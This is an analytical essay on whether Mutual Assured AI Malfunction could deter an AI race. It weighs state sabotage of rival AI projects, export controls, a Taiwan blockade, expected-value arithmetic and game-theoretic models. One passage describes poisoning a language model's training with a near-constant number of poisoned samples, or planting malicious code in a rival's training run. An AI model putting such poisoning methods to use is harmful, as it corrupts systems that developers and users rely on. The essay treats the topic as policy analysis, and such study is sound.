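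AI also helps defenders, and AI developers more than most. They have the strongest models months before anyone else and the source code of their own systems, so they can look for flaws that an outsider has to find by probing. They can also use AI to watch their networks for intruders. A state that has spent years getting secret access to a laboratory might therefore lose it quickly.

Companies that supply electricity and cooling equipment are harder to defend than the laboratories. A laboratory can rewrite its software within days, but a power company may use the same control equipment for decades and cannot shut down a station every time a supplier repairs a flaw. For some years, AI may therefore make it harder to break into the leading laboratories and easier to break into their suppliers. Attackers would then find it easier to interrupt a project than to corrupt it unnoticed, whereas Hendrycks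 and colleagues hope that quiet sabotage will make missiles unnecessary.

### Has any state done it?

No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier AI project. Two incidents come fairly close.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training. It denied rumours that he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and cost it tens of millions of dollars, and said its commercial products were unaffected. The case is good evidence that an insider can disrupt AI training. But ByteDance caught the intern, and as far as anyone knows he was not working for a foreign government.

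In January 2025, as its R1 model was becoming famous, DeepSeek restricted new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. Chinese security researchers traced some of the traffic to addresses in the United States. The addresses do not identify the attackers, since hackers routinely work through computers in other countries. The attacks hit DeepSeek's public service, and DeepSeek did not report any damage to its research.

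No state is known to have disabled a rival's frontier AI project. This is strong evidence that no state has bombed or openly wrecked one, because employees, customers and satellite analysts would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against covert interference, which even the developer might not have noticed.

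## Is the vulnerability mutual and lasting enough to deter?

Malfunction is "mutual" and "assured" only if each power's attack could set the other's AI project back far enough to ruin its chances of success, rather than merely damage it.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that, unlike nuclear retaliation, an attack on an AI project is not guaranteed to succeed. A cyberattack might not stop the research, and the victim of a missile strike could move its training elsewhere while it rebuilt. The attacker would have risked a war to gain some time. They add that a state with little confidence in its own attack cannot threaten it convincingly.

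An anonymous reader who replied to their article accepts that uncertainty about attacks makes MAIM less stable than MAD, but sees this as a problem for later because security is currently terrible and there are few frontier data centres.

### Three claims and a six-month delay

In a later essay, Delaney restates the argument for MAIM as three claims, each assuming the ones before it, and gives his confidence in each.

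1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. China will therefore attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

He concludes that attacks, or the threat of them, will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. He also concludes that the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together under that threat, and that people should try to bring this about.

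Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney calls the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But his estimate for Chinese attacks already includes that delay, so the chance of a six-month delay is 70 per cent of 60 per cent, or 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. The remaining 17 per cent is the chance that China attacks, American projects lose at least six months, and the United States carries on, which would be a sabotage contest. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show how attacks could delay American projects without deterring the United States.

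How much a six-month delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind in 2025, so a delay of that length would have let it catch up. That might satisfy a government that feared domination, but it would do much less for one that feared a loss of control, because the dangerous research would still start six months later.

### How repeated attacks add up

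In a hypothetical case, a project divides its computing equally among three sites, and a rival disables one of them for six months. The project loses a third of its capacity during that time, which equals two months of full-capacity work. If the rival does this every six months, the project continues at two thirds of its normal speed, and research that would have taken two years takes three.

In general, if each attack sets the project back by L months of full-capacity work and attacks come T months apart, the project runs at 1 − L/T of full speed. It halts only if L is at least T. To halt the project in the example, the rival would have to disable one site every two months or all three every six months.

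| Invented case, with an attack every six months | Work lost per attack | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal sites, one disabled for 6 months | 2 months | Two thirds |
| The same, but the project rents half of what it lost | 1 month | Five sixths |
| The same three sites, but repairs take 18 months | 6 months | Zero, once all three are down |
| One site holding everything, disabled for 6 months | 6 months | Zero |

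The 18-month case matters because repairs can be slow. Amazon's damaged sites in the Gulf, for example, were still offline after six months. But the attacker has to succeed every time, against a victim that now expects an attack.

### What lengthens or shortens the delay

A developer that loses a site can look for computing capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI computing capacity probably does not go to the leading developers. Much of this other capacity is American. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Other customers are already using the capacity, so some of them would have to give it up, perhaps on government orders. The leading developers could also take a much larger share within a few years, which may leave less capacity to turn to.

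Growth also makes up for losses. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and finds that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a developer growing at this rate lost a third of its chips but kept adding new ones as planned, it would be back at its old level in about three months. After a year it would have only about 10 per cent less capacity than without the attack.

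That calculation assumes new chips keep arriving. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that chip production now limits how fast companies can expand, and that new factories take years to build. A developer could therefore replace lost chips only with chips meant for someone else. If an attacker could stop the supply, the damage would grow over time instead of fading. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

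A state that steals its rival's model narrows the gap without delaying anyone, which is why the reader's reply to Wildeford and Delaney counts theft as a kind of maiming attack. Delaney doubts that a thief with too few chips could keep up even with the same model. Theft also makes sabotage less effective, because once several developers have a model, disabling the one that made it no longer stops the work.

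An attacker might also cause delay by creating doubt. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or claim that it had, so that the United States could not trust its own models with military work. Larger training runs may offer little protection. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes research in which corrupting a large language model took a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, however much data the developer used. The length of the delay is unknown because it depends on how long engineers would need to become confident that a model is clean.

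Delaney expects only one method of attack to delay an AI project by years. The attacker would have to start a nuclear war by setting off a small number of nuclear explosions high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would damage the power grid and electronics across the country.

### What China and the United States could each lose

The United States has far more AI computing than China, both to lose and to hold in reserve. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Perhaps a third of China's AI computing at the end of 2025 had been smuggled in. The median estimate of the smuggled amount is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million.

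China and the United States both have large sites that a rival can find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track one in Inner Mongolia, building by building. In August 2026 the site held about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore hold about 1.2 million, more than half of China's total stock a few months earlier. China could remove far more computing with one successful attack than the United States could, but the United States has about seven times as much computing as China.

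Replacing the chips might take less time than the size of these sites suggests. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Horinger's chips equal about five weeks of Huawei's production, and those in Colossus 2 less than three weeks of Nvidia's. A determined government could have new chips sent to the victim first. Replacing the buildings would take longer. Those at Horinger took about two years from the start of work on the shell to full operation, so the victim would need to house the new chips elsewhere.

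China's chip supply is more fragile than America's in peacetime. Huawei's AI chips need fast memory that Chinese factories cannot yet make in large enough quantities, so Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The United States can therefore slow China's recovery from an attack just by enforcing its trade rules. However, Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's production capacity as vast. That capacity should help China rebuild data-centre halls and power supplies faster than it can replace the chips.

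China also has fewer ways to strike openly. Delaney notes that Washington probably could not tell whether China's existing long-range missiles carried nuclear or conventional warheads. A Chinese attack meant to be limited would more likely involve hackers, agents or smuggled drones, while the United States could also use conventional bombers.

### Taiwan

China's strongest leverage over American AI may be its ability to cut off Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips in the world's AI data centres, including Nvidia's. According to Bloomberg Economics research carried by Insurance Journal (2026), a war in Taiwan would severely reduce global access to advanced processors and cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year.

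Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a semiconductor supply shock. That figure covers the whole economy, and for AI alone the United States may be more exposed. American export controls have already pushed Huawei towards processors made in mainland China. A blockade of Taiwan would not directly stop their production, but it would cut Nvidia off from its main manufacturer.

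Even so, a blockade would freeze the American lead for some time before reversing it. If the United States holds 72 per cent of the world total given by Stanford HAI, it has about 12 million H100-equivalents to China's 2 million. At its 2026 rate of production, Huawei would need more than a decade to make up the difference. Huawei would presumably increase production, and American chips would wear out, but China could not expect to overtake the United States in computing power within a year or two.

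A blockade is also a poor way to stop a particular project, because it would hurt every developer that buys from TSMC and China's own economy. It works more as punishment than as denial. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that eliminating a rival's AI programme may not be feasible, and that an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war.

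The threat should weaken as production moves to the United States. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a January 2026 trade agreement in which Taiwanese companies committed $250 billion to American chip and AI industries. TSMC has expanded its plans in Arizona several times. But for the next few years, most of the chips will still come from Taiwan.

China also has a less violent option, restricting supplies. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) counts control over critical points in the supply chain among China's strengths. In October 2025 Beijing announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used throughout the electronics industry. It said it would review uses in advanced chips case by case. It suspended the rules the next month as part of a trade truce.

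### Russia and other nuclear powers

Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and experienced hackers and saboteurs, but no AI project near the frontier. It can threaten American or Chinese projects, and the United States and China cannot deter it by threatening to disable a Russian one. They would have to threaten something else, such as its oil exports or armed forces.

Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot hope to win by competing. Russia also appears to have experience with sabotage. In July 2024 parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at DHL depots in Germany and Britain. Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence and suspected a rehearsal for attacks on flights to North America. Moscow denied involvement. If Russian intelligence did recruit people to post firebombs, it could probably recruit others to damage a substation or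 cut a data centre's cables.

Sabotage may not do lasting damage. *Against racing to AGI* points out that even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had a severe effect. It warns that a state unable to do enough damage by sabotage may see few other ways to survive. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

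This complicates Delaney's recommendation that the United States and China advance slowly together. China might feel safe under this arrangement, but Russia would see two rivals approaching superintelligence instead of one. North Korea, with a smaller arsenal, could face the same choice.

### Does deterrence need symmetry?

Unlike MAD, MAIM only has to restrain whoever is closest to superintelligence. If the leading projects are American, China's ability to stop them matters most, and the United States' ability to stop Chinese projects might not matter much.

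MIRI recalls that its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, openly proposed a one-sided version in 2023, calling for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country outside it. But those members would have accepted the same limit themselves. Under a purely one-sided threat, an American government that stopped while China kept going would lose its lead. Delaney expects China would provoke escalation if it attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. He also thinks a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits in return. The American ability to damage Chinese projects would help to enforce those limits, so both sides need to be vulnerable, though not equally.

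The larger difficulty is that the United States, the country most in need of deterring, is also the hardest to stop. An attacker would have to disable about 86 per cent of American computing capacity to reduce it to China's level. Stopping a single intelligence recursion could require disabling much less, if it ran at one or two known sites and no other American developer was ready to start its own. Those conditions may hold at the beginning of a recursion, but they become less likely as more companies reach the same point.

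The present vulnerability may not last either. The reader who defended MAIM against Wildeford and Delaney argues that states should preserve it, for instance by leaving their data centres unhardened or threatening any project that tries to build a large one underground.

### Export controls

The United States already uses export controls openly to slow a rival's AI. Since October 2022 it has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

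The controls greatly limit China's AI computing. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Yet after more than two years of controls, Wildeford and Delaney still judged China to be only about six months behind, helped by smuggling, copying and better methods. This is the best available evidence of what a long chip shortage does to a national AI effort, and it suggests that bombing data centres would also slow a capable rival more than stop it.

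Export controls are not maiming attacks, and Delaney lists them separately, among other measures that put pressure on a rival. Deterrence also requires that the penalty depend on what the rival does. Washington did not promise to lift the controls if Chinese developers stayed away from an intelligence recursion, so China gains no relief from them by holding back. When President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, he asked for a quarter of the revenue but did not ask for limits on Chinese AI.

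The export controls may even make a deterrence regime harder to achieve. A threat to cut off chips has little force against a country that already cannot buy them. The controls also give China more reason to fear that it will fall behind for good, and they leave its AI developers with less to lose if a war closes TSMC's factories.

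## Would a government carry out the attack?

Attacking a rival's AI project could have consequences ranging from the loss of one useful hacking tool to a nuclear war. How much a government would risk depends on how dangerous it thinks the project is, whether it expects an attack to remove the danger, and how it expects the victim to respond. Outsiders can't measure these beliefs, but simple arithmetic can show how they combine.

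### The attacker's calculation

Let p be the chance that the rival's project will lead to disaster if nobody interferes, and q the chance that an attack would prevent that disaster. Let L be the loss the disaster would cause, and C the expected cost of attacking, including any retaliation. A government that considers only these four things will attack if

p × q × L > C

Suppose a disaster would cause a government a loss of 100 on some scale, and an attack has a 30 per cent chance of preventing it but would itself cause a loss of 10. The attack makes sense only if the government thinks the disaster is at least 33 per cent likely. If a covert operation has the same chance of success but would cause a loss of only 2, it makes sense once the disaster seems about 7 per cent likely. These numbers are invented and only illustrate that the smaller the loss from attacking, the less likely the disaster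 has to seem before an attack makes sense.

Against a nuclear power, the main drawback of an open strike is the risk of war. If a nuclear war would be about as bad as the disaster, L cancels out, and the government should attack only if this lowers the chance of disaster by more than it raises the chance of nuclear war. A government that thinks disaster 50 per cent likely, and gives the attack a 30 per cent chance of preventing it, could accept a 15 per cent risk of nuclear war. Leaders have run such risks before. Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, recalled that Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

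An attack can be much more likely to destroy its target than to prevent a disaster. A missile may be almost certain to destroy a data centre, but if the project resumes elsewhere six months later, the attack will have prevented a disaster only if someone used those months well, for instance to negotiate or to catch up. When generals tell leaders that a strike will succeed, they may mean only that it will destroy the data centre.

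The inequality also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose a government thinks disaster 40 per cent likely. With the same figures for the strike, attacking now brings an expected gain of 12 for a cost of 10, a net benefit of 2. If the government could wait six months and learn for certain whether the project was dangerous, it would attack only if it was. That attack would have a net benefit of 20, and there is a 40 per cent chance it would be needed, so waiting has an expected net benefit of 8. Waiting is better unless the strike's chance of success falls below 15 per cent in the meantime.

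In March 2025 three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published a commentary on the MAIM proposal, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Mazarr restates the argument, a state may be able to block an attack altogether if it reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes. The rival would want to wait for better evidence but would fear waiting too long. The analysts predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

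They also doubted that either country would attack, because neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to doubt threats against a whole national AI industry, but a weaker reason to doubt a threat to stop one intelligence recursion at one or two known sites.

### Retaliation

Mueller returns to the attacker's choice in a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. He writes from the point of view of a government that wants to protect its own AI projects and sorts its options into three groups: making attacks likely to fail, threatening to punish them, and reassuring rivals so that they see less reason to attack.

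The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is behind in the AI race. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player happy to give up a rook for the opponent's queen. If China expected to lose the race, it might accept the loss of its own leading AI project to destroy the American one. The United States would then have to threaten something China valued more, but a threat to escalate is less credible than a threat to respond in kind.

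Mueller thinks the American nuclear arsenal and armed forces already do much to deter large attacks, since even a small chance of nuclear war is frightening. He says much the same of China. Below some threshold, though, an attacker could do limited damage with little risk of a nuclear response, and neither side is likely to know in advance where that threshold is. Explicit red lines might help, but they also show a rival how far it can safely go. Mueller also notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to enforce theirs over the past decade.

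Mueller's aims are hard to combine with MAIM. MAIM works only if each government believes its rival would dare to attack its AI project, and Mueller looks for ways to deter such attacks. Every convincing threat of retaliation raises C and so makes the threat of sabotage less convincing. Both the United States and China already have strong reasons to deter attacks on their own territory, whatever they think about AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) bases RAND's Rideout strategy partly on making the AI industry more resilient. A government that followed this strategy would weaken the threat of sabotage further.

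The two approaches overlap only on reassurance. Citing *Superintelligence Strategy*, Mueller mentions the possibility of deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure a rival. He points out that this would be difficult because the infrastructure is large, has many spare parts, and mostly belongs to several private companies. A state also cannot make its projects as safe as possible from attack while keeping them vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals.

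### Covert attacks would come first

The lower the ratio of an attack's cost to its chance of success, the less likely disaster must seem before the attack is worthwhile. A covert operation at a fifth of the cost of a strike therefore becomes worthwhile at a lower perceived risk of disaster if it has more than a fifth of the strike's chance of success. In the example above, covert sabotage with only a 10 per cent chance of working would become worthwhile once the government thought disaster 20 per cent likely, against 33 per cent for bombing. Above 40 per cent, bombing would be the better choice because its higher chance of success would justify the extra cost.

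Very cheap attacks are hard to deter. Mueller observes in a footnote that a high chance of failure deters an attack only if trying is expensive, and that some attacks on AI would need very little investment. For example, an operation that costs 0.1 and has a 1 per cent chance of preventing the disaster is worthwhile if the government thinks the disaster is at least 10 per cent likely.

An attacker risks little, partly because the victim may never learn who did it. Mueller thinks retaliatory threats will do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain hidden, though an attack small enough to hide may also achieve less. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI, and military hackers little reason to prepare attacks on its data centres, because that is their job even when the stakes are low.

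But preparing an attack is a much smaller step than launching one. Using secret access may reveal it, so C includes the value of every later operation that the same access would have allowed. This may help explain why no state is known to have sabotaged a frontier AI project.

If governments did attack, they would probably begin with covert methods, which do little to deter while they stay secret. A state could therefore carry out several covert operations, each sensible on its own, without making a threat.

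Better security could remove this early stage. *Against racing to AGI* considers a future in which better monitoring makes covert sabotage increasingly impractical and AI projects can resist cyberattacks. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. In the example, a government that thought disaster 20 per cent likely would no longer have an attack worth making. It would do nothing until it thought disaster more than 33 per cent likely, and its first move would then be to bomb the site, without the warning that a milder attack might have given the developer.

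### Why a developer might carry on

In the best-known objection from their RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state that halts its AI programme bears "essentially the same costs" as one that suffers a maiming attack (quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja). The state loses its programme in both cases, but if it carries on, it has some chance of keeping the programme.

As in the earlier arithmetic on denial, a developer that would spend 10 to win 100 should carry on unless it thinks failure is more than 90 per cent likely. Money it has already spent doesn't count, because stopping won't bring it back. Once it has spent 8 of the 10, it is risking only the remaining 2, and should carry on unless it thinks failure is more than 98 per cent likely. The threat therefore weakens as the project nears completion, which is when rivals would most want it to work.

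The table below combines the two calculations into a simple picture of deterrence. The rival thinks the project has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which it counts as a loss of 100, and it counts carrying out an attack as a loss of 10. The developer is deciding whether to start the project. Both know how likely an attack is to stop the project, and for simplicity, stopping it also prevents the disaster.

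| Chance that an attack stops the project | What the rival does | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 per cent | Leaves it alone | Carries on | An unrestrained project |
| 20 to 90 per cent | Attacks | Carries on | A sabotage contest |
| Above 90 per cent | Would attack | Holds back | Deterrence |

The middle range is wide because the rival needs only a reasonable hope of success to attack, while the developer gives up only when failure is nearly certain. If a covert operation costs 2, the range begins at a 4 per cent chance of success. It is hard to keep a large developer from rebuilding, so most of the attacks that now seem possible probably fall in this range or below it.

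The table also assumes the developer knows that the rival will attack. Any doubt weakens the threat further. A developer that sees an 80 per cent chance of an attack, and an 80 per cent chance that the attack would work, puts the risk of failure at 64 per cent and carries on. Even if the weapon were certain to work, the developer would stop only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that the rival would use it.

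The commentary's premise is questionable, though. A company that halts its most dangerous research can still sell its existing models and rent out its data centres, unless an attack has burned them down, which may also have killed some of its employees. If suffering an attack adds a loss of 50 to the loss of the project, the developer should give up once failure is more than 60 per cent likely. That is a big change, and it would matter most to private companies, whose investors can put their money elsewhere, and less to governments that regard AI as a matter of survival.

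### The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats of sabotage would do more than make a determined rival spend money on hardening. Other states would respond to the rival's project with increasingly severe measures, showing how seriously they took it and that they were prepared to go further. If the rival strengthened its defences and refused all talks, the other states would know its intentions and could justify stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a state that expected such a response would pursue dominance whatever the consequences.

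The most persuasive part of their reply is that rivals should threaten particularly risky methods, especially an intelligence recursion, to push the developer towards safer ones. This gives the developer a third option besides racing and stopping. Suppose a recursion would be worth 100 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending in sabotage, while slower research directed by people would be worth 60 and has a 10 per cent chance. Each costs 10. After costs, the recursion is worth 40 on average and the slower research 44, so the developer chooses the slower research, even though the threat is far too weak to make it give up AI altogether.

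This can happen only if the rival can tell the two methods apart and the developer believes that the slower research will not be sabotaged. If both methods carried a 50 per cent risk of sabotage, the recursion would again be the better choice. The reply therefore describes something states could build, through communication and inspection, more than something they already have.

The commentary also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state bidding for total dominance is the coercive one, and that sabotaging its project would be self-defence. They expect other countries to accept this view as they learn how dangerous superintelligence is, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. If they are right, attacks will come to do less diplomatic damage to the attacker. But they concede that building superintelligence is not yet widely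 seen as a grave escalation. A leader deciding today would have to defend the attack to people who would see it as a foreign government blowing up a technology company.

### Would superintelligence undo nuclear deterrence?

All these calculations depend on how bad a rival's success would be. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that it would be much less bad than many people assume, at least for countries with nuclear weapons. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean everything from present systems to superintelligence.

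Fearon's starting point is that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of America's population, but the United States cannot safely invade it and has had no visible success in coercing it to give up its weapons. Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could expect to win. Now it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

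To escape this, a state with superintelligence would need either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. To disarm its enemy, the state would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The enemy could deploy more decoys. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the enemy could even put its missile submarines in a lake inside its own borders, a suggestion Fearon credits to his colleague Andrew Lim.

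Fearon thinks cyberattacks don't solve the problem either. A cyberattack would disable the enemy's command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect their nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now.

A perfect missile defence would be harder still, because an enemy could send more missiles or use ones that change course unpredictably. It could also avoid using missiles. Fearon asks why small nuclear devices couldn't be smuggled into a country if large quantities of drugs can be. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

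Fearon warns against reasoning from imagined, unlimited AGI powers. If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no defence would be adequate, and the only sensible policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. The inequality has the same weakness, because a large enough L makes any attack worthwhile, however unlikely the disaster and however slim the chance of preventing it.

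If Fearon is right, a government has much less reason to attack. If the loss in the original example is 30 instead of 100, an open strike is not worthwhile even when the government is certain that the rival will succeed, because the expected benefit is at most 9, less than the 10 it would lose by striking. Covert sabotage still makes sense, but only when the government thinks disaster is at least about 22 per cent likely. Nuclear weapons therefore discourage sabotage in two ways, by protecting the lagging state from domination and by protecting the leader from attack.

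Fearon's argument has gaps. He says he has no considered view on the danger that AI systems might act on their own, and submarine-launched missiles will not deter an AI that nobody controls. His chapter would therefore do little to reassure a state that feared losing control of AI. Many of his countermeasures would also take time to put in place, and AI might improve itself too quickly for states to finish them. Fearon says his conclusion does not depend critically on when AGI arrives, but he accepts that a shorter timetable could create a greater risk of panic. He also expects states to respond to weaker nuclear deterrence with arms races that would themselves be dangerous.

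### What leaders believe

A government can attack because of a danger that does not exist. Mueller argues that stability depends less on how fast AGI is progressing and what it would do than on what leaders believe about both. A leader who read Fearon's chapter might put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, but the same leader might put it at 40 per cent after listening to alarming forecasts instead. With the figures for the first strike above, the leader should leave the project alone at 5 per cent and bomb it at 40 per cent, although the project is the same in both cases.

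Companies influence these beliefs. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate the military power of AGI when its rival is nervous. He admits that the American government has little influence over this compared with companies and individuals, who have strong incentives to make large claims to attract investment. Claims meant for investors may therefore raise p for the Chinese government.

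For deterrence to work, the two governments' beliefs also need to match. Suppose American leaders agree with Fearon while Chinese leaders fear domination. The Americans will see no reason for China to take the enormous risk of attacking, so they won't expect an attack and won't hold back. China may then attack. Deterrence fails even though China is willing and able to act, because the Americans misjudged what China fears.

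Chinese leaders may not fear domination. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely enough to form roughly accurate beliefs about it, but he notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let Americans reach superintelligence first, then copy their work and use it more effectively. An attack would interfere with that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control what an American company had built. Mazarr judges that neither side has so far acted as though a decisive moment were near.

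Desperation could change this. Mueller cites Japan, which began a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders found the alternative intolerable. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they were about to lose the race for good. But he also emphasises that deterrence often works. Wars between states have been rare, especially in the past 80 years, even though many governments have hated each other, and leaders tend to avoid wars whose risks they recognise. He expects large wars to remain the easiest to deter, and small or hidden attacks the hardest.

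Analysts still disagree widely about the overall risk. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that would tempt a state into a preventive war over AGI, and they consider such a war much less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues do. They include the danger that the leading state might attack to secure its advantage, which is mostly absent from MAIM. The trailing state would then have to worry about an attack even if it had threatened nobody.

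### Sabotage in game theory

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. They look for equilibria, combinations of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Root (2026) applied this method to the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND.

Root begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma that the two countries play once. Both would enjoy the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. The invented payoffs below illustrate why, with the American payoff listed first in each pair.

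| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China refrains, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by refraining. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by refraining. Sabotage is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore sabotage and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both refrained.

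Root then adds the sudden arrival of "wonder weapons", repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps players cooperate. With the payoffs above, a country that sabotages once gains 1 immediately but could lose 2 in every later round if its rival never trusts it again. Cooperation can therefore survive if the chance of another round is at least one in three. A plausible reason for pessimism about AI is that a country that thinks it will win the race for good may not expect any later rounds.

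In his last version, Root adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI, or the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation. Suppose, in the invented example, that any sabotage also creates a shared danger that lowers each country's payoff by 2, perhaps because both then rush their work. Sabotaging a rival that refrains now brings 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither country wants to attack first. But if the rival attacks, refraining brings −2 and attacking back brings −1. Mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are then both stable, and which one results depends on what each country expects of the other.

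Root's one-shot result does not support MAIM, though it is easily mistaken for support. In its equilibrium, both countries sabotage each other. Under deterrence, the attack stays unused because the other side holds back to avoid it. A Prisoner's Dilemma played once cannot produce deterrence because neither country can make its choice depend on what the other has done, so neither can threaten to attack if the other starts a recursion. A game about deterrence needs at least two steps, in which the developer chooses first and the rival responds. Whether the threat works then depends on the payoffs.

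### Different assumptions, different answers

Other models of the same two countries reach quite different conclusions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines whether a country will speed up its AI research by giving less attention to risk. In the model, exactly one country builds AGI and receives a payoff A, while the other receives a smaller benefit B from adopting the technology later. Both countries have the same information and choose at the same time.

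If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk of haste, both countries tend to accelerate. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incentives will favour speed until countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. The model does not include sabotage, and because it assumes that someone will build AGI, it could not represent an attack that prevents AGI even if the countries wanted to carry one out.

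*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race directly with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of striking. Striking becomes worthwhile only when the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

If a first strike has a 50 per cent chance of success, a cost of 10 and damage of 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,020 to justify it. If the damage doubles, the figure rises to 2,020. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive, and if the enemy's force is certain to survive, no prize is large enough.

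In the paper's AI race, by contrast, the damage from a catastrophe does not affect a country's decision to go ahead. Waiting does not make the catastrophe any less likely, because the country's rival may cause it anyway, and both would suffer. Neither country has to fear retaliation, either.

Sabotage might supply the missing penalty, which is roughly the purpose of MAIM, because it would fall only on the country that raced. The paper's assumption about waiting is also questionable. With only a few serious competitors, the danger might well fall if one country stopped, since there would be one fewer risky project and the others would have less reason to hurry.

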